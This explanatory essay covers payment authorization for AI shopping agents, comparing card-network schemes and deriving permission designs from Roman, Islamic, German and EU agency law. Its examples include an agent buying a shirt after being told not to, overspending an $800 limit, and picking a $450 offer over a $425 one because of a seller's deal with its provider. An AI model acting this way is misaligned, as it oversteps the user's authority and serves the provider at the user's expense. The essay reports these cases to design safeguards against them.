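Visa's scheme relies mainly on the rules Tang describes for companies that enable payments by AI agents. A user's $800 limit therefore works only if the company handling the purchase applies it properly. If it doesn't, Visa may be able to fine the company, but by then the laptop payment will probably have gone through.

Mastercard developed a system called Verifiable Intent with Google, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, and the FIDO Alliance received it in 2026 along with AP2. The system is meant to let other companies verify what the user authorized, so it is more useful for proving what the user instructed than for deciding who pays when the agent misreads the instruction.

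American Express has its own program, Agentic Commerce Experiences, and ChatGPT Wallet was the first product to connect to it. American Express's protection against incorrect purchases by AI directly addresses the user's loss. But that protection might be harder to use for a wallet purchase, because American Express could point out that the customer had approved the item and the total.

All three networks helped build ChatGPT Wallet, so the same user may have an approval record from OpenAI, a token from the network and whatever protection the card offers, but only the card's protection can give the user any money back.

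### Why AI agents depart from instructions

These systems matter partly because AI agents do not reliably do what users ask. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), language models sometimes invent answers, lose track of a long task or misjudge how confident they should be. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the result.

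An agent could make a bad purchase because it invents a return policy that the merchant doesn't offer, or forgets the $800 limit after comparing forty laptops. It might also treat "max $800" and "$800 max" differently, even though they mean the same thing. It would be reasonable, however, for it to treat "up to $800" as firmer than "around $800".

Reid and colleagues write that AI agents have become much more capable since late 2024, especially in software engineering. But they distinguish capability, which is whether an agent can do a task, from reliability, which is whether it succeeds every time. Their chart of this progress shows the length of software tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. That is a reasonable way to track progress in programming, where people can test the code and try again. An agent that made purchases at the same success rate would get 20 of every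 100 wrong, and some of those would be non-refundable. The 80% figure is a threshold chosen for the chart and doesn't measure how often shopping agents actually fail.

Reid and colleagues say AI is strong at software partly because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly. If they are right, agents should learn to respect a maximum price sooner than they learn to choose a suitable hotel, since a program can check whether a price is within the limit but not whether a hotel is suitable. Better models will not necessarily fix conflicts of interest. The software that chose a $450 offer over a $425 one because of a deal with the seller may have done exactly what its provider wanted.

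An agent can also go wrong because it has more access than its task requires. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one, but the agent orders one anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, giving it an access token that still permits checkout. The shop sees the valid token but not the instruction, which never leaves the AI provider's system.

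The shop's record of the order, the provider's record of the instruction and the payment company's record of the charge can then all be accurate without showing that the user authorized this purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require the agents it covers to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require anyone to link those records across companies.

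### Which mistakes the checks would catch

The table applies three checks to purchases described earlier. A price cap blocks any payment above a set amount. A product field lists the exact items the agent may buy. A signature check makes the merchant refuse any order without a mandate that the user has signed.

| Mistake | Price cap | Product field | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying $950 for a laptop with an $800 limit | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
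| Paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs | Catches it if the user set a lower cap | Misses it | Catches it only if the user had not authorized a purchase |
| Buying a $790 laptop with the wrong keyboard | Misses it | Catches it if each keyboard version has its own ID | Misses it |
| Booking flights for the wrong weekend | Misses it | Catches it if the user listed specific flights | Misses it |
| Booking a hotel 40 minutes from the beach | Misses it | Catches it only if the user listed acceptable hotels | Misses it |
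| Accepting a no-refund term | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Choosing a $450 offer over a $425 one | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Buying a shirt after an instruction not to buy | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

Buying the $950 laptop is one of the easiest mistakes to prevent, because the user gave a number. The product field is powerful, but the user has to list the right flights or hotels in advance.

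The signature check reliably catches only the shirt purchase. It shows that the user gave some permission, which helps when the agent should not have bought anything, but a bad choice within that permission still has a valid signature. The check would miss even the shirt purchase if the shop also accepted ordinary access tokens.

When users approve the final order, as in ChatGPT Wallet, attentive ones can catch several more of these mistakes, including the eggs and the keyboard if the screen describes the items fully. They would not learn about the cheaper offer, because they see only the one the agent chose.

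### How often it happens

None of this shows how often AI agents exceed their instructions in real purchases. One agent did pay a surprising price for a dozen eggs, but a single purchase cannot give a rate, and the shirt and the family holiday are invented examples. Reid and colleagues report that researchers often have no agreed way to measure how frequently individual agents fail.

In experiments, researchers set the tasks and know the correct answers, so they can measure how often an agent gets those tasks wrong. The results may not carry over to real shops, where prices change, pages contain advertisements and users give vaguer instructions. An error rate for one model may also be out of date within months.

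Complaints are a poor measure of how often agents get payments wrong. Many users will never notice that an agent paid $20 too much, and some who complain will simply have changed their minds. The AI provider is in the best position to count the errors because it has both the instruction and the result, but it has little reason to publish an unflattering number.

Under AP2, a credential provider that refuses a payment for breaking a price limit must return a receipt with an error. Counting these receipts would show how often agents try to overspend, including attempts that cost nobody anything. The count would not include the hotel 40 minutes from the beach, because no check failed when the agent booked it.

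## Designing permissions from the legal rules

Most of the rules on agents who exceed their authority determine who pays after something has gone wrong, but they also suggest what a user should settle before an AI agent starts shopping. The common law, the European codes and Islamic law are similar on much of this. For example, all three hold an agent to a clear limit when the seller knows about it and restrict agents from dealing with themselves. They differ more on what silence means and whether a user can approve a purchase afterwards, so the designer of a permission has to choose on those points.

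| Design rule | Legal basis | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| State the kind of thing, maximum price, quantity and last date | An agent must know the subject of the mandate | How much custom may fill in |
| Accept a better price but not a different product | Majalla, articles 1470 and 1479 | What counts as better when an offer is cheaper but stricter |
| Cap the money the agent can reach | The Roman *peculium* | Whether the cap also limits what the user owes |
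| Let merchants check the limit | A merchant that knows the limit cannot rely on appearances | Whether merchants see the figure |
| Hold an order that breaks the limit | Suspended contracts | Who may withdraw in the meantime |
| Treat silence as refusal | German Civil Code, section 177 | Whether to reverse this for purchases within the limit |
| Send a cancellation to everyone who relies on the permission | German Civil Code, sections 170 to 173 | How often merchants must check |
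| Allow no helpers or self-dealing without consent | Majalla, articles 1466 and 1488 | How specific the consent must be |

### Fields the user has to fill in

The first two fields, the kind of thing and the maximum price, come almost directly from the Majalla's rules on what an agent must know. The maximum should include tax and delivery, because the total is the figure a payment company can check.

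If a user leaves a field empty, the software should have to ask rather than choose. The Majalla draws the same distinction between "buy cloth" and "buy any cloth you like". A user who wants the software to choose can select "any" for that field, but the provider should not select it in advance. Someone looking for a surprise present could select "any" for the type of item and enter $60 as the maximum price.

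The quantity limit has to cover purchases by all the agents the user has asked to buy the item. Under clause 6/5 of AAOIFI's agency standard, in the text from IM Research, agents appointed under separate contracts may each act independently unless the principal requires them to act together. A user who asks two shopping assistants for the same laptop could therefore receive two, with both purchases properly authorized. If both assistants have to pay from the same digital wallet, the wallet can count their combined purchases.

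A permission also needs two dates, the last day on which the agent may buy and the last day on which its purchases may incur charges. The second date rules out a subscription bought at the last minute that would keep charging after that date.

### Better offers

If the agent finds the laptop for $760 and the offer satisfies every other field, it should buy the laptop without asking. The user should keep the $40 saved. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and bills the principal $10,000. The duty of loyalty forbids that, and software can enforce the rule by charging the user only what the merchant receives.

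Other improvements are harder to recognize. Delivery on Tuesday instead of Friday, for example, is worse for someone who is away until Thursday. By default, the agent should therefore count only a lower price as an improvement, and users can add others. A cheaper offer that rules out returns is worse in one respect, so the agent should ask the user first. It should always get the user's approval before buying a different model, even if the deal is better.

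### A wallet with a fixed sum

Roman law let an owner limit what he could lose through an enslaved person's dealings. The owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for the slave to trade with. *The Digest or Pandects*, translated by Scott (1932), gives the jurists' definition of this fund as what the slave held with the owner's permission, separately from the owner's accounts, after deducting any debts to the owner. A merchant could not sue the slave but could sue the owner on the slave's contracts, normally only up to the value of the fund. If the fund held 1,000 coins and the slave owed the owner 200, a seller who was owed 950 could recover at most 800.

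Merchants did not always like this result. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes a man who had contracted with a slave and heard from the owner that liability was limited to the fund. In about AD 222, the man asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue for the rest.

The cap had exceptions. For instance, a master who drained the fund by fraud was still liable. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, count six legal actions against masters, three of which carried unlimited liability. One of those three applied when the master had ordered the transaction or ratified it later. Another applied when the master had appointed the slave to run a business and the transaction fell within the scope of that appointment. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a wallet holding $800, with the user liable for more only after approving a specific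 purchase.

Heine and Quintavalla note that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital *peculium*" along these lines. They warn against taking the comparison between software and slaves too far, because slaves were people who could think and feel, and could do far more than software can.

Historians disagree about how important the fund, or *peculium*, was in business. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, describe slave-run businesses as an indirect way to achieve limited liability. The historian Fleckner, excerpted in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013), objects that no surviving source shows anyone using the *peculium* to organize larger ventures, and that its rules suited them poorly. This disagreement matters little for a purchase as small as a laptop. The Digest explains that the word means a small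 sum of money or a small amount of property.

A prepaid wallet is still weaker than the Roman fund in one respect, because it limits what the agent can pay but not what the user can owe. If the wallet holds $800, a card payment of $950 fails, but the agent might still agree to pay $950 by invoice or in monthly instalments. Copying the Roman cap would require the merchant to accept that it can claim only what is in the wallet. The merchant would have less reason to refuse if the wallet reserved the money for that order, so that the user could not withdraw it first.

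Each task should have its own wallet. If a user keeps $800 for the laptop and $150 for groceries in the same wallet, the agent can spend all $950 on the laptop. In Scott's translation of the Digest, the jurist Ulpian applies a similar idea to a slave with two shops. He would keep the creditors of each shop separate, so that one group was not paid from the other shop's goods.

### Limits the merchant can check

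Ulpian also explained how a Roman principal could stop outsiders from relying on a business manager's apparent position. The principal had to post a notice in front of the shop, in plain letters and in a language suited to the place. A customer who claimed that he couldn't read it or hadn't noticed it would lose. But if rain destroyed the notice or somebody took it down, the principal was liable, even if the manager had removed it to deceive the customer. The exception was a customer who took part in the fraud.

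These rules translate well into software. The limit should travel with the order in a standard field that every checkout can read, and a merchant that ignores the field should still be bound by the limit, like the customer who did not look up at the notice. The user would bear the risk of a missing limit, so the AI agent must not be able to remove it. Tying the limit to the payment credential prevents removal, because an order without the limit then can't be paid for. Ulpian also held principals liable if they kept changing whom they allowed to deal with the manager. A user should therefore be able to change a limit for future orders, but not for one the merchant has already accepted.

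Merchants who can see the user's limit may raise their prices to match it. A shop that normally charges $700 for a laptop may charge $800 if it knows the buyer will pay that much. Wagman argues that merchants, payment firms and anyone who later arbitrates a dispute should be able to verify the relevant limits without unnecessarily seeing the user's private instructions.

One way to do this is for the wallet to return only yes or no when a merchant checks whether a price is within the limit. A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, can give the same answer without the merchant having to trust the wallet. The wallet first publishes a sealed record of the limit, then proves that the sealed number is at least as high as the price. An arbiter can open the record if there is a dispute.

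A merchant that can keep asking questions can work out a hidden limit. If the limit is a whole number of dollars between $500 and $1,000, the merchant can find it with nine yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. The wallet should therefore answer only about a signed offer that the merchant must honour, and only once a day for each merchant. These restrictions would prevent some honest bargaining. Comparing several shops also helps, since a shop that raises its price to $800 will lose the sale to one that still charges $700.

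### Holding an order until the user answers

When an offer falls outside the permission, the agent should be able to reserve it without buying it. Clause 2/2/4 of AAOIFI's standard sets out this middle course, in which an agent can start at once but must go back to the principal before disposing of anything.

The same standard has a separate category, conditional agency, in which the agency itself depends on the condition. Suppose a user writes, "Buy this laptop if I approve the price." If the whole agency is conditional, the software has no authority before the approval, and even reserving a laptop would be the act of a *fuduli*. If clause 2/2/4 applies instead, the software can search, negotiate and reserve before the approval, and only the purchase has to wait. A well-drafted permission should therefore attach the condition to payment and acceptance, not to the whole task.

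Card payments have a similar step, where the merchant reserves an amount and collects it later. But reserving the money does not suspend the contract, which may already exist if the agent has accepted the offer. To prevent this, the order has to state that there is no contract until the user approves the order. The AI agent then acts as a messenger for that purchase, and the user accepts the offer personally.

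This avoids much of the disagreement about ratification. Jurists who reject approval after the fact have no reason to object, because the user approves before there is a contract. The user also doesn't have to rely on the rules about who owns a laptop that an agent bought for too much.

The parties still need to decide whether the merchant may withdraw during the hold. If the merchant cannot withdraw, the user can wait for free to see whether prices rise, so the hold should be short. Two hours is probably reasonable for a laptop, while an airline might want a fee to hold a seat for a day. English law generally enforces a promise to keep an offer open only if the other side gave something in return, which is another reason to charge a small fee.

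Approval requests should state the total price, how far it exceeds the limit, the refund terms, the deadline and what happens if the user doesn't reply. They should reach the user through a channel where the AI agent cannot answer them. Reid and colleagues explain that the harness, their term for the software around a language model, can include approval checkpoints. The harness or the wallet should hold the purchase until the user approves it, because a model that has lost track of the limit may also lose track of its instruction to ask.

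### Confirming or objecting

Under article 6 of the European Law Institute's model rules, suppliers that do not simply let consumers opt out must choose between a confirmation model, in which silence counts as refusal, and an objection model, in which silence counts as consent. The rules, which the institute's fellows adopted in April 2025, are only a model for legislators.

The two models suit different purchases. The user has already authorized an order within every limit, so a short period for objections is enough. For an order outside the limits, silence should not count as approval, because the user may be asleep or may not have seen the message. The German two-week rule also treats silence as refusal, though a purchase by software needs a much shorter deadline.

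European consumer law may restrict the objection model. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) questions whether an AI agent can acknowledge the duty to pay under article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a doubt that also arises under the German button rule. If a human must acknowledge it, a system that relies on silence would have trouble complying, even for a $790 laptop.

Busch raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API" for software that trades directly with a shop's systems without using buttons. Software could use this interface to cancel a contract, as a person can with the required withdrawal button. An AI agent could then return a laptop as easily as it ordered one.

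### When it is worth asking

For purchases within the permission, the agent should ask the user before buying when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and the risk that the offer disappears. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Purchase | Probability of a mistake | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Ask? |
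|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual eggs for $4 | 1% | $4 | $0.04 | $1 | No |
| A $790 laptop with free returns | 2% | $20 | $0.40 | $1 | No |
| A $790 laptop with no refund | 2% | $240 | $4.80 | $1 | Yes |
| Concert tickets that may sell out | 5% | $300 | $15 | $40 | No |

The two laptops cost the same and are equally likely to be wrong, but a mistake costs far more when the user has to resell the laptop. Refund terms can therefore matter more than price in deciding when to ask. Wagman suggests letting users set such a condition with the instruction "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Waiting is expensive for the tickets because the user has a one-in-five chance of losing tickets worth $200 more to them than the price.

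The probability should come from records of similar purchases rather than the language model's own estimate, since Reid and colleagues report that such estimates are often inaccurate. A provider with thousands of past orders can count how many customers returned a laptop because it was the wrong one.

An agent has no authority to buy above a firm limit without asking, so the rule cannot justify such a purchase, however small the expected loss. The agent can only ask or drop the offer. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the user agrees, times what the user would gain, exceeds the cost of asking. A 10% chance of a $30 gain is worth $3, so a request that costs $1 makes sense. For a laptop at $1,400, the chance that the user agrees might be one in a thousand, and the agent should keep looking.

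People who receive too many requests may stop reading them. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with several agents, and Busch mentions "click fatigue" as a weakness that may affect AI agents less than people. Neither measures how quickly shoppers stop paying attention, so a rule such as "at most three requests a day" has no sound basis yet.

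The effect could still be large. Suppose an agent makes 50 purchases a month, 48 like the eggs and two like the non-refundable laptop. If it asks about all of them, the user might read one request in five carefully, at a cost of $1 each, and tap through the rest at 10 cents each. Asking then costs $14 a month and prevents about $2.30 in expected losses. If the agent asks only about the two expensive purchases and the user reads nine in ten such requests, asking costs about $2 and prevents $8.64. Unnecessary questions about eggs can therefore increase expected losses, because they make the user less likely to read the question about the laptop.

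### Cancellation, helpers and paid sellers

A cancellation should reach the provider, the wallet, any helper agents and every merchant that holds the permission. The simplest way to do this is to make each credential expire after an hour unless the wallet renews it. The wallet stops renewing after a cancellation, so a merchant that never receives the message can rely on the credential for an hour at most.

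Users should also be able to cancel an agent's power to pay separately from the service. Under AAOIFI's clauses 4/3/2 and 4/2/7, a paid agency is binding, and a principal who ends it early without a reasonable excuse owes the full fee. A provider might therefore be entitled to the rest of a year's subscription, but it should not be able to keep spending the user's money while they dispute the fee.

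Helper agents should have no power to accept terms or pay unless the user names them. A helper the user allows should have a limit no higher than the first agent's, and cancelling the first agent should also cancel the helper, as under the Saudi rule.

Providers should do more about conflicts of interest than mention them in the terms of service. Busch observes that an AI agent's reasons for choosing an offer are harder to see than a search ranking, and suggests that providers may need "loyalty by design" obligations. Article 12 of the European model rules requires providers to disclose potential conflicts, and article 15 requires them to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. Disclosure protects users less than consent, which the German and French codes require for self-dealing. A permission could exclude sellers that pay the provider unless the user allows them.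 If the user does, the permission could require the agent to show the best offer from a non-paying seller beside the paying seller's offer, so that a user considering a $450 offer would also see one at $425.

### A permission for the laptop

The user's permission could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The named model, new, with a US keyboard |
| Quantity | One, counting purchases by all agents |
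| Maximum | $800, including tax and delivery |
| Last date for buying | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Later charges | None |
| Refunds | At least 14 days to return it |
| Payment | In full, from a wallet holding $800 |
| Better terms | Accept a lower price; accept no other model |
| Sellers | Any, except those that pay the provider |
| Helper agents | May search, but may not accept terms or pay |
| Ask about | Offers up to $1,000, or offers without returns |
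| Deadline for a reply | Two hours; no reply means no |
| Visible to merchants | Everything except the maximum and the asking range |

At noon on Wednesday, the agent finds the laptop for $950 with no right to a refund.

1. The model, quantity and date match the permission. The price and the refund terms do not, so the agent cannot accept the offer. Because the price is under $1,000, it may ask.
2. The agent asks the shop to hold the laptop until 2 p.m. The order states that there is no contract before the user approves.
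3. The shop asks the wallet whether $950 is within the limit, and the wallet answers no. After that, the shop cannot reasonably believe that the agent has authority to buy.
4. The wallet sends the user a message: "This laptop costs $950, which is $150 over your limit and about $50 more than usual. You cannot return it. Approve by 2 p.m. or the order will lapse."
5. If the user doesn't reply, the hold ends and the agent keeps looking until Friday. If the user approves, they add $150 to the wallet for this order only, and the shop receives $950.

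A user who approves has knowingly accepted the price and the refund terms, and can no longer rely on the $800 limit. If the shop ships the laptop without waiting for approval, it has received no money and would have to pursue the user for payment, whereas in the original example the user had to pursue the shop for a refund.

More usefully, the message also gives the usual price, about $900. The user may prefer to raise the limit to $900 and keep the 14-day return period, which would save $50 compared with the offer. The agent should suggest this if there are offers on those terms.

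Filling in thirteen fields is a lot of work for one laptop purchase. Most of them can be saved settings, since a user's preferences, such as avoiding non-refundable purchases, probably stay the same from one purchase to the next. The software can draft the rest from the request and highlight anything it guessed, such as the keyboard. The user then has to check only two or three entries.

### Purchases across borders

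A permission cannot override every law that may apply to it. Suppose a German user's agent deals with a French shop. Under the permission, no reply counts as a refusal, but the French procedure for checking an agent's authority treats silence as confirmation. The shop would struggle to use that procedure if it had already learned from the wallet that the price was over the limit, because it would not be in doubt about the agent's authority. A court might still have to decide which country's law applies.

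The parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on the rules beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner designed their draft terms partly for businesses whose national law has no suitable rules. One clause requires each company to set its software's parameters to match the contract and promise that it has done so. Another option lets a company adopt an unexpected order by promptly notifying the other side, which resembles ratification. An online marketplace could include such terms in its rules, so a buyer and a seller in different countries would both have accepted them.

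However, a contract term cannot determine whether the law recognizes a contract made by software. The drafters also say that consumer terms would need adjusting to fit the rules on unfair terms. The European Law Institute's project with UNCITRAL also covers consumers and runs until March 2027.

Until then, the safest settings are those that work under the strictest law likely to apply. For example, personal approval is valid almost everywhere if given before the contract, but not if given afterwards. Such settings are less convenient, and a user who buys only from local shops may not need them.

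### Wishes that do not fit in a field

Users can turn some wishes into fields with a little effort. "Near the beach" could mean within a ten-minute walk, and a user who wants good concert seats could list the acceptable sections. Wagman also proposes that permissions record the user's priorities and the trade-offs they would accept, such as a longer walk in return for a quieter hotel. Software can use that information to rank offers, but a payment company could not reliably check whether the ranking was correct.

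Riedl and Desai explain that the duty of loyalty is supposed to save the principal from writing everything down, because it requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit when the instructions don't cover a situation. A provider could accept a similar duty in its contract. The duty would help most when the software favoured a seller for the provider's benefit, and less when it merely made a poor guess about what the user would like.

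The order in which an agent asks the user about such guesses matters. Reid and colleagues write that an early error in a long plan affects every later step. An agent planning a family holiday should therefore confirm the weekend before it books anything, because the flights, hotel and car all depend on it. It can then book a hotel with free cancellation and show the user the location on a map. If the user thinks 40 minutes from the beach is too far, changing the hotel costs nothing.
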